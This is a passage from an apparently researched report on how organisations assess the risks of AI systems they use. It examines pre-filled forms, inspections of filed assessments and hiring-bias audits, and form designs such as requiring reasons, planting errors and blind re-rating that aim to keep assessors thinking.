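Research on creative writing has found a similar effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Govers and colleagues, found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but their collective work less diverse. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's suggestions also made people's labels more similar.

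Govers and colleagues are more optimistic. Teams with AI listed more items, and their average uniqueness score was no lower, which the researchers interpret as a sign of diverse ideas. But the raters judged whether each item was specific to the AI system being assessed, not whether other teams had also thought of it, so three teams could list the same specific risk and all score well. One participant wasn't sure about the effect either: "it can influence us, maybe we would come with different ideas".

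Other findings count against the simplest form of this worry. Zhang and colleagues' tool listed different harms for different systems, with more harms to well-being for medical diagnosis and more about unfairly distributed opportunities for hiring and loans. Language models also give somewhat different answers each time, so running one repeatedly may fill some gaps. If organisations use different models, or give the same model detailed information about their own staff and customers, their drafts should differ more.

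People working without AI don't produce independent lists either, as the copied model cards show. A tool like RiskRAG inherits the gaps in those cards, and if developers publish its drafts as new cards, later versions may retrieve the tool's own earlier output. However, the maker of a shared tool can fix an omission for every user at once, which is much quicker than correcting thousands of copied cards. Someone has to notice the omission first, which is more likely if some organisations still start with their own list.

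Researchers could test this by having many teams assess the same system, some using blank forms, some using one shared model and some using several models. For each group, they should count the average number of real risks listed per team and the number that no team listed. In the hospital example, the average would suggest that the shared model was a clear success.

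## What do inspections of completed assessments find?

Auditors and researchers have also inspected the AI risk assessments that organisations actually file. Their reports often group together four different failures. Suppose a state agency uses software that flags unemployment claims for possible fraud. Its assessment could be:

- *missing*, because nobody at the agency assessed the software
- *excused*, because an official decided that the rules don't cover it
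- *hollow*, because an officer signed a completed form without thinking about the answers
- *mistaken*, because an officer investigated for a week and still rated a serious harm as unlikely

Only a hollow assessment is direct evidence that people have stopped judging. An assessment may be missing because the agency never saw a form, pre-filled or not, and an official who exempts a system from assessment may be right to do so. Hollow and mistaken assessments are the hardest to tell apart because both can contain the same wrong rating of "low".

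### Missing or excused?

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, and to publish the results. Because the auditor is independent, the audit isn't a self-assessment, but each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

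The 95% of employers may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants. Some may never have heard of the law, or may have done an audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

The employers' replies suggest that many decided for themselves that the law didn't apply to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore give different answers and both be right. But an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Employers that were ignoring the law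 also had little reason to reply.

Agencies in California must report any high-risk automated system they use. In the first survey, none of the nearly 200 agencies reported one, although CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the state uses algorithms to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued. One of the six had been in use for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The department attributed the increase to a more thorough evaluation, which included meeting and questioning agencies.

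The California Department of Technology describes interviewing only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of them then withdrew that answer, which left four with systems on the list. At least one withdrawal seems reasonable, since the Department of Finance was using AI to analyse bills, not to make decisions about particular people. But these interviews can't show whether any of the about 165 other agencies that returned the survey, all reporting no high-risk systems, should have reported one.

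Some agencies may not realise they have anything to report. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, officials at the US Small Business Administration believed between 2021 and 2023 that the agency had no reportable uses of AI. A senator later asked why it hadn't reported some uses even though it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

A New York City agency that skips an AI risk assessment may not be breaking any rule. The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found in 2026 that the city did some of its assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city also relies on agencies to report their own AI tools and has no complete inventory, so an inspector can't work out what share of the tools has been assessed.

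### Ratings that came before the assessment

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that organisations had given risk ratings to some AI systems without properly assessing them. The 70 organisations it covered reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They said they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, yet they classified most of their systems as "minimal risk".

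Van Noordt (2024), in slides on the investigation, quotes one organisation's explanation of its ratings. It had rated fairly simple AI, and AI with no effect outside the organisation, as "minimal", and advanced text and image processing as "limited". It had not yet done the actual classification, and added that "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems" when it did.

These provisional ratings resemble pre-filled answers. Whoever does the actual classification will find "minimal" already in the file, and the experiments with auditors suggest that people sometimes keep such a rating when the facts no longer support it. The published findings don't include how many ratings were later changed, so this organisation may have corrected all the wrong ones.

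The Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. High-risk systems will have to meet extra conditions under the EU's AI Act. DutchNews (2024) reported that the court's spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, told a broadcaster there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". Van Noordt writes more cautiously that there "might be" an incentive to downplay the risk.

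Despite the incentive to give low ratings, "minimal" may be the right rating for most of the Dutch systems, because about two-thirds of them mainly improve internal processes and have no direct effect on citizens or businesses.

### Ratings that changed at a deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Energy had relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs had reclassified four deployed uses as retired or not yet deployed.

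All these changes removed the requirement to have the safeguards. The timing looks suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted staff to read the definition carefully. The Department of Energy's original label may have been wrong, because a general office assistant probably isn't the main basis for important decisions about anyone.

The Department of Veterans Affairs also filled in nine fields about safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, or 810 answers in total. A reader of the inventory can't easily tell whether those answers are based on a year of testing or were just filled in over a few days.

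Other agencies left fields blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. That share may have fallen since then, because the Department of Veterans Affairs has most of the high-impact uses.

Counting blank fields can reveal neglect, or at least unfinished paperwork, but not answers given without any real assessment. It also gives agencies a reason to pre-fill. If an agency's software entered "testing completed" in every empty field, its compliance would appear to rise to 100% even if no one had done any testing.

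Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. In 2024, agencies had marked 207 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, they placed 175 of these (85%) in the new high-impact category and downgraded the other 32. They upgraded only eight uses.

Agencies appear to have kept 85% of the labels and lowered more than they raised, but they may have reconsidered every label, and the criteria had changed. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policies, thought it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of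 the decision-making process at all. If the new test is too narrow, even officials who apply it correctly will downgrade systems that deserve closer checks.

The public usually sees only the inventory, not the assessment behind it. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Department of Labor has a form for recording risks and assigning a risk category, but that the assessment itself doesn't appear to be public. Federal assessments must include a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system and a signature from someone who accepts the risk. Outsiders would need to see the reviewer's comments to judge whether the review changed anything.

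### Signs of a hollow assessment

The New York hiring audits offer more to inspect because employers must publish the results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports. Each audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's *impact ratio* is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

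Some audits used invented applicants, which the city allows if there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that in some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are about equally high for men and women no matter how the tool treats real people, so such an audit will almost always make the tool look fair. This is the clearest example of a hollow assessment in these inspections, because the auditor filled in the results without measuring the tool. Only 16% of the reports used invented data, and not all of those used random scores.

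The researchers also found reports from different employers with many identical results, including ones posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and Citizens. These matches may be legitimate, because New York lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, whereas identical answers in a self-assessment might suggest copying. Pooled results show the tool's average effect across several companies, but a reader can't tell from them how it works at any one company.

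The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. A few of these successors resemble carried-forward answers because they appear to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. An audit can't detect problems that began after the period its data covers. But the auditors may have had no newer data, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed.

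Other audits may be wrong even though the auditor followed the rules. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Suppose also that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If those 50 women had all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27.

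Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. That share is still too high to take the published ratios at face value, but it doesn't show that the tools discriminate.

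Inspectors also see only the audits that employers choose to publish. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. *Null Compliance* found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The larger collection looks less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an audit with many ratios has more chances to include a low one.

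The inspectors can be careless too. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

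Canada publishes completed assessments, but these contain little of the assessor's reasoning. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) points out that in the assessment for a system that sorts visa applications, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation. The other answers are mostly choices from a list. A reader can see that an official chose "moderate impact", but not how much thought went into the choice.

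The software may also influence those choices. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, it scores the answers in real time. A team could therefore change an answer, see how the score changes, and change it back. This can help the team learn which features make a system risky, but the team can also use it to get the score below a boundary. The published form gives only the final answers, so it wouldn't show which of these happened.

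World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often completed the early Canadian assessments, and that officials thought quality improved when legal and other specialists took part. The Treasury Board has since written a guide to make answers better and more consistent, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. These opinions point to mistakes by people who lacked the right knowledge more than to hollow assessments.

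Comparing the number of published assessments with the number of AI systems would also be misleading, because the government's register of systems includes early research and tools that make no decisions about people, neither of which needs an assessment. The register contains more than 400 systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Departments had published only 18 assessments when The Conversation's earlier *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* appeared.

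### Records and observed conduct in medicine

Researchers in hospitals can compare what staff do with what staff record. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations on children. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the checklist before the first incision in every case, but the observers found that no team had carried out every item. On average, teams carried out four of the 13 items.

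The record was therefore perfect even though most of the work had not been done. A hospital inspector who saw only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Surgical teams fill in a new checklist for each patient, so this also shows that people can complete a form without doing the work it records, even when they have no answers from last year or AI draft to rely on.

Doctors' notes are closer to a pre-filled form, because electronic records often let doctors insert standard text. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine trainee emergency doctors as they saw 180 patients. Audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the parts of the body that the doctors noted asking about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those that the doctors noted examining.

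Doctors may have done some of the unconfirmed examinations, since they can look at a patient's skin without an observer noticing. Standard text is a plausible cause of the rest, but American doctors could also earn more for longer notes, and the study had no group that wrote notes without standard text. The study shows that a detailed record can describe work nobody did, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from pre-filling.

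Making a checklist compulsory may achieve little if people complete it without doing the work. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both changes. But the results are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, and three months may be too short for teams to change how they work.

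Supporters of checklists reply that checklists save lives when teams really adopt them. In a study of eight hospitals around the world by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff introduced a checklist with training and local leadership. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

For comparison, Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that 14 hospitals in South Carolina had completed a voluntary checklist programme. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it may be better managed anyway, but the results still suggest that checklists can reduce deaths.

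AI risk forms are harder to check by observation, because an observer can see a surgeon confirm the patient's name but can't see whether an officer has weighed how likely unfair discrimination is. Observers could still record whether the officer opened the project file, spoke to anyone affected or looked at test results. If an officer rated eight risks without doing any of these, the ratings would probably not reflect any real assessment, even if they happened to be right.

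### Why inspections rarely isolate pre-filling

Public inventories and published assessments usually contain only the final answers, so an inspector can't tell whether an officer chose a "low" rating or kept one the software had pre-filled.

Comparing pre-filled forms with blank ones could mislead, even with a record of which answers were pre-filled. In an invented example, a department uses pre-filled forms for 500 routine tools, such as transcription software, and blank forms for 500 systems that affect people's benefits. Experts find that 5% of the ratings on the pre-filled forms are too low, compared with 15% on the blank ones. The whole difference could arise because routine tools are easier to assess, even though pre-filling appears to cut the errors by two-thirds.

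If teams that are short of time choose the pre-filled form and other teams start from a blank one, the pre-filled forms will contain more errors even if pre-filling itself has no effect.

Researchers can compare decisions made shortly before and after a sudden change in the software, as Hausman did with detention decisions when the recommendations changed. A department that plans to introduce pre-filled forms could make a better comparison by choosing half its offices at random to start six months before the rest. It would need to keep a copy of every answer the software supplied. Experts could then rate a sample of systems from both groups of offices without knowing which form the officers had used.

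## Which form designs make assessors think?

If pre-filled answers make an organisation's ratings worse, the organisation can change what assessors must do before submitting a rating, without going back to a completely blank form. For instance, it can require them to choose a rating themselves, commit to one before seeing a suggestion, or explain why they are keeping an answer. Researchers have tested several of these designs, though mostly on tasks other than risk assessment.

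### Requiring a choice

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that used a kind of required choice for its pension plan. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join. The company then switched to a telephone system in which employees who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

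Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among employees whose form required them to decide whether to join. On average, they also chose a savings rate that the other employees took up to 30 months to reach. The company didn't assign employees to the two systems at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. But those changes made joining more attractive to employees without the form, so the form's effect was probably larger than the measured difference.

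Only 5% of employees failed to return the form, although the company had no formal penalty for not returning it. Carroll and colleagues think this was because the form came in a packet with legally required documents and the personnel department sent reminders. Similar measures could probably get most assessors to fill in empty risk fields.

The study shows that people make a choice when required to, but not that they choose well. An assessor can satisfy the requirement by clicking "low" eight times. In the experiments with auditors, which are more relevant here, blank forms improved ratings of risks that had changed but worsened ratings of risks that hadn't.

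An empty field also does little if last year's rating is still in view. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after reading background facts, then estimated a quantity. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from that number, as a share of the distance between the number and the truth. A score of 0 means that people repeated the number, and 1 means that their estimate was as far from it as the truth was. The average was 0.51 when the number came before the facts and 0.68 when it came after.

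Moving an old rating to the end of the page may weaken its influence without removing it. The experiment's averages imply a larger effect than the one reported, but both are in the same direction. A form could go further and hide the old rating until the assessor has entered a new one.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

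Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which are meant to interrupt quick judgments and make people think. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. A further group had no AI. These are the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
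|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Thinking for themselves apparently led some people to reject good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design were correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

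If those estimates are accurate, forcing people to think improves overall accuracy only when more than about one in five suggestions is wrong, and a good language model may be wrong less often than that. Still, a design that catches more false "low" ratings could be worthwhile on a risk form even if it adds some needless corrections, because missing a serious harm is usually worse than discussing a minor one.

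The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Answering first does have the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the assessor thought.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though chance could explain those two differences. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its risk form by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors.

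Participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work improved more on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11% with the forcing designs. The rate for other participants rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Forcing designs may therefore help less with assessors who don't enjoy such work, even though those assessors need the help most.

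A newer experiment, reported in *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot. A second group started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor, and their own draft had to contain a position and a supporting argument before they could switch to a chatbot that would write text for them.

On average, text copied from the AI made up 27% of the second group's essays, compared with 47% of those written with the ordinary chatbot. The second group spent longer writing but less time on a later task, in which everyone checked AI-written passages about the same sources. Total time didn't differ significantly. An assessor with no such later task might not make up the extra writing time.

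A third group got access to AI drafting on a schedule copied from the second group, regardless of what they had written. They copied just as little, at 25%, so the delay or the tutor may explain the reduction better than having to write an argument first. The comparison is less clear because 34 of the 94 people in this group never got access before submitting, some because of a software fault. The researchers also recruited this group separately instead of assigning it at random.

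For an AI risk form, the equivalent would be having the assessor list and rate a few risks before a model drafts anything. Some teams in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred that order. But the essay experiment measured how much people copied, which doesn't determine whether their answers were correct, so it can't show whether the final ratings would be better.

People who have their own answer may also give it up quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI's estimate. When they saw the AI's estimate, they moved on average about halfway towards it from their own. A pathologist who estimated 20% alone would move to about 30% if the AI's estimate was 40%. They seemed to move further under time pressure.

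Moving halfway toward the AI's answer makes sense if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. But a risk form that records only the final answer doesn't show whether the assessor changed their rating. If the software saves both the first and final ratings, a reviewer can see that an assessor chose "high" before reading the AI's draft and "medium" afterward, and can ask what in the draft justified the change.

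### Reasons for keeping an answer

Many forms make people explain why they changed a pre-filled answer but not why they kept one. Beck and colleagues found that extra work of this kind discourages changes. Requiring a reason in both cases removes the difference in effort.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students on a data science course. The students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misstated what the results would mean.

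All the students decided on each suggestion separately, but about half also had to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting it. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the others, a difference that could be chance. Unlike the forcing designs in the meal experiment, this requirement seems to have reduced errors without making people reject more good advice.

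Both groups had seen a note saying that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The students without the requirement still accepted nearly two-thirds of the flawed suggestions, which is further evidence that a general warning isn't enough.

The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly gave vague reasons, such as "it's reasonable". One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", without checking whether the evidence existed. Some students rejected all the flawed suggestions with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". They were right to reject them, so a formulaic reason doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, but a reviewer can learn nothing from it.

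Writing reasons also took time. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without. The extra 22 seconds or so per decision is trivial for the eight risks on the Australian form, but it would add about 37 minutes to a form with 100 pre-filled answers, and the last reasons would probably be worse than the first. It makes sense to require reasons only for answers that affect the risk rating.

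Asking for evidence may work better than asking for a reason, because someone else can check the evidence. The form could require an assessor who keeps "low" for unfair discrimination to name the test that supports it, its date and the groups it covered. Memory isn't a good substitute for that evidence. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had made their decisions in simulated flights, the pilots tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. Similarly, an assessor could sincerely write that the test results looked fine without having seen any.

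More questions don't always help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted an error in three of them. Some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

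People accepted fewer flawed drafts when they got questions about assumptions than when they got what-if questions. The researchers conclude that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but neither type was significantly better than no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who got the assumption questions gave less accurate feedback than people who got none. Because these results conflict, the experiment is not a good reason to add either type of question to a form.

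Participants found the two types of question more helpful together than alone, but the combination didn't improve their accuracy. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, also cites work in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse. It mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors too. If a warning appears beside every answer, assessors may learn to dismiss it without reading it.

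### Filling in facts but not judgments

Pre-filling is safest for facts that an assessor can look up. A wrong fact is easier to notice than a wrong judgment, especially if the form gives the source and date of each fact.

A form could also keep old judgments unless the facts behind them change. Suppose last year's assessment covered a chatbot for 200 staff, and this year the assessor changes the "users" field to "members of the public". The software could clear every rating that depends on who uses the chatbot, such as those for discrimination and access to services, and keep the rest. The auditors' results support this combination.

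The software would need a record of which ratings depend on which facts, and a mistake in that record would leave an outdated rating in place. Some risks also change while the facts in the form stay the same. If hackers discover a new way to attack language models, the chatbot's security rating may be out of date even though the chatbot has the same name, users and data. So ratings that nobody has reconsidered would still need to expire.

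### Starting from a high rating

A form could pre-fill every risk as "high" and make assessors justify anything lower, much as some laws presume that certain uses are high-risk. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason why a default that suits almost nobody can be useful. People who tend to put off decisions may tolerate a mediocre default for years, but a very bad one gives them a reason to act sooner.

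In the pension savings model, each person knows something about their own needs and loses money by keeping a bad default. The argument applies to risk forms only if leaving a wrong "high" in place causes trouble for the assessor. On the Australian form it would, because a "high" leads to extra sections and senior oversight. If a "high" had no consequences, assessors could leave it unchanged as easily as a "low".

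The drawback is that assessors will look for reasons to lower the rating. They may write the same sentence about human oversight for every risk, and someone has to read their reasons and reject the weak ones. If nobody does, the ratings will end up where the project team wanted them, with more paperwork. If teams leave harmless tools at "high", senior staff will have less time for the dangerous ones.

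A high pre-filled rating is most suitable when missing a danger would be much worse than doing an unnecessary review, and when someone independent reads the assessor's reasons. An empty field is better for routine tools because it doesn't push the rating in either direction.

### A second assessor

A second assessor helps most if they rate the system before seeing the first assessor's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 risk ratings in a draft are too low and that each assessor, working independently, misses 30% of such errors. The first assessor then misses three on average. If the second works independently, they miss 30% of those three, so about one error remains. If the second reads the first one's form and misses 80% of those three, between two and three remain.

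Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment suggests that the second number may be more realistic when both people read the same AI draft. To be independent, the second assessor needs to work from the project file without the draft, or at least enter ratings before opening the draft.

The organisation also needs a rule for when the two assessors disagree. Always taking the higher rating catches more dangers, but it adds false alarms. If each assessor independently misrates 10% of harmless risks as serious, 19% will be rated serious on the combined form. Having the assessors discuss their differences avoids some of these false alarms, although the more senior person may simply win the argument.

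A second assessment costs almost as much as the first, so few organisations could afford one for every system, including minor ones such as spelling checkers. They could reassess systems near a boundary between risk levels, where one wrong answer is most likely to change the rating, and a random sample of the rest. If they reassessed only systems with high ratings, they would miss those wrongly rated low.

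### Signatures and accountability

Some remedies sound plausible but don't work, such as having people sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed before filling in the form. Signing first was supposed to make people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. Moving a signature box costs nothing, and governments around the world worked to apply the finding.

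The evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, which found no benefit from signing first. One of them repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of the original 101. All five original authors took part in the new work.

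They also found a problem in the insurance data. Customers reported their cars' mileage, and those who signed at the top seemed to admit to driving more. But before the experiment, their cars already averaged about 15,000 fewer miles than the other group's. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large difference between groups of that size. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), one of its authors.

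The new studies compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show that signatures are useless. Even if signing first did reduce lying, it would do little to help an assessor who honestly believes a wrong answer, such as an officer who has missed a privacy risk.

Holding people accountable for their work is a more serious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It didn't clearly help the professional pilots. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation.

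Accountability can also make people reject good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see how much they did so. The drop was equivalent to rejecting 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. If managers praise assessors for changing pre-filled answers, assessors may change correct ones to look diligent. Managers should therefore judge assessors on whether their final answers are right, which requires someone to check at least a sample.

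### When a blank form is worse

In the meal experiment, wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, but correct ones helped enough to raise accuracy overall. Based on the experiment's averages, participants would have done better without AI only if more than about 44% of the suggestions had been wrong.

Carroll and colleagues similarly find, in their analysis of pension plans, that a required choice is best when people have different needs and tend to put off deciding. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than they do. A hundred offices that install the same transcription software in the same way probably need the same answers about encryption, and a specialist can write them once. The offices may differ in what they record, so each should still judge its own privacy risk.

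A blank form is also a poor choice for someone who doesn't know what could go wrong. An inexperienced assessor could instead write a short list of risks first and then see a standard list or a model's suggestions, which keeps their own ideas and adds some they would have missed.

### Planting errors

An organisation can test its own forms instead of relying on experiments with students and online workers. The most direct way is to plant errors and count how many of them assessors catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether they spotted it.

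For a risk form, specialists could write a realistic project file and a pre-filled assessment in which some answers contradict the file. Assessors would complete the assessment as a practice case, so that the planted errors could not affect the approval of a real system. The errors should include misjudged risks as well as wrong names and dates.

The organisation also has to count correct answers that assessors change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes *over-reliance*, which means accepting wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice. Beck and colleagues measured both with two simple fractions:

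- undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
- overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

A new design is clearly better if it lowers either the fraction of wrong suggestions that assessors accept or the fraction of correct ones they reject, without raising the other. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent more time on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, so slowing assessors down may only replace one kind of mistake with the other.

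Half of the planted ratings should be too low and half too high. Suppose assessors correct 12 of 15 ratings that are too high but only 6 of 15 that are too low. This would suggest a downward bias, which the total of 18 out of 30 would not show. With so few errors, the true gap between the two correction rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 72 percentage points.

Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well assessors catch mistakes. Assessors who know they are doing a practice case may check more carefully than they do when busy, and a case with many errors will keep them alert. Mixing a few practice cases into normal work would give a more realistic result, as long as staff know this happens and someone removes the cases before they reach an approving officer.

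### Blind re-rating

Planted errors show what assessors can catch, but not how accurate their real assessments are. To measure accuracy, an organisation can have specialists re-rate the systems in a random sample of completed forms. The specialists should see the project file but not the original or pre-filled ratings, because they may anchor on those too.

Suppose specialists re-rate 50 risks. They keep 32 of the original ratings, raise 15 and lower 3. If the assessors' errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The original ratings are therefore lower than the specialists' for some systematic reason.

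If specialists raise the risk ratings on pre-filled forms, pre-filling may not be the cause. Specialists might be more cautious than project staff on any form, or the assessors might know about a safeguard that the file doesn't mention. The organisation can check this by also having specialists re-rate a sample of forms that started blank, ideally after assigning the two kinds of form at random. If specialists raise 30% of the ratings on both kinds, the pre-filled answers are probably not the cause.

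Two specialists should rate some of the same systems separately. If they disagree with each other on a third of the ratings, it would be normal for them to disagree with a third of the ratings on the original form too. The organisation might then need clearer definitions of "possible" and "unlikely" more than a new form.

### Comparing keep rates

The easiest test of whether assessors are thinking uses records that the software may already hold. The organisation compares how often assessors keep pre-filled answers when a relevant fact has changed and when none has. Assessors who think about the answers should keep fewer of them after a change.

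In an invented example, a department looks at 40 pre-filled risk ratings for systems that have gained a new group of users and 40 for systems that have stayed the same. Assessors kept 30 of the ratings for the changed systems (75%) and 36 of those for the unchanged systems (90%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

Assessors replaced ten of the first 40 ratings and four of the second 40, which suggests that they responded to the change. With so few ratings, the plausible range for the gap is about −1 to 31 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The range is even wider if the 40 ratings come from only five forms, because one careful officer could account for several of the replacements.

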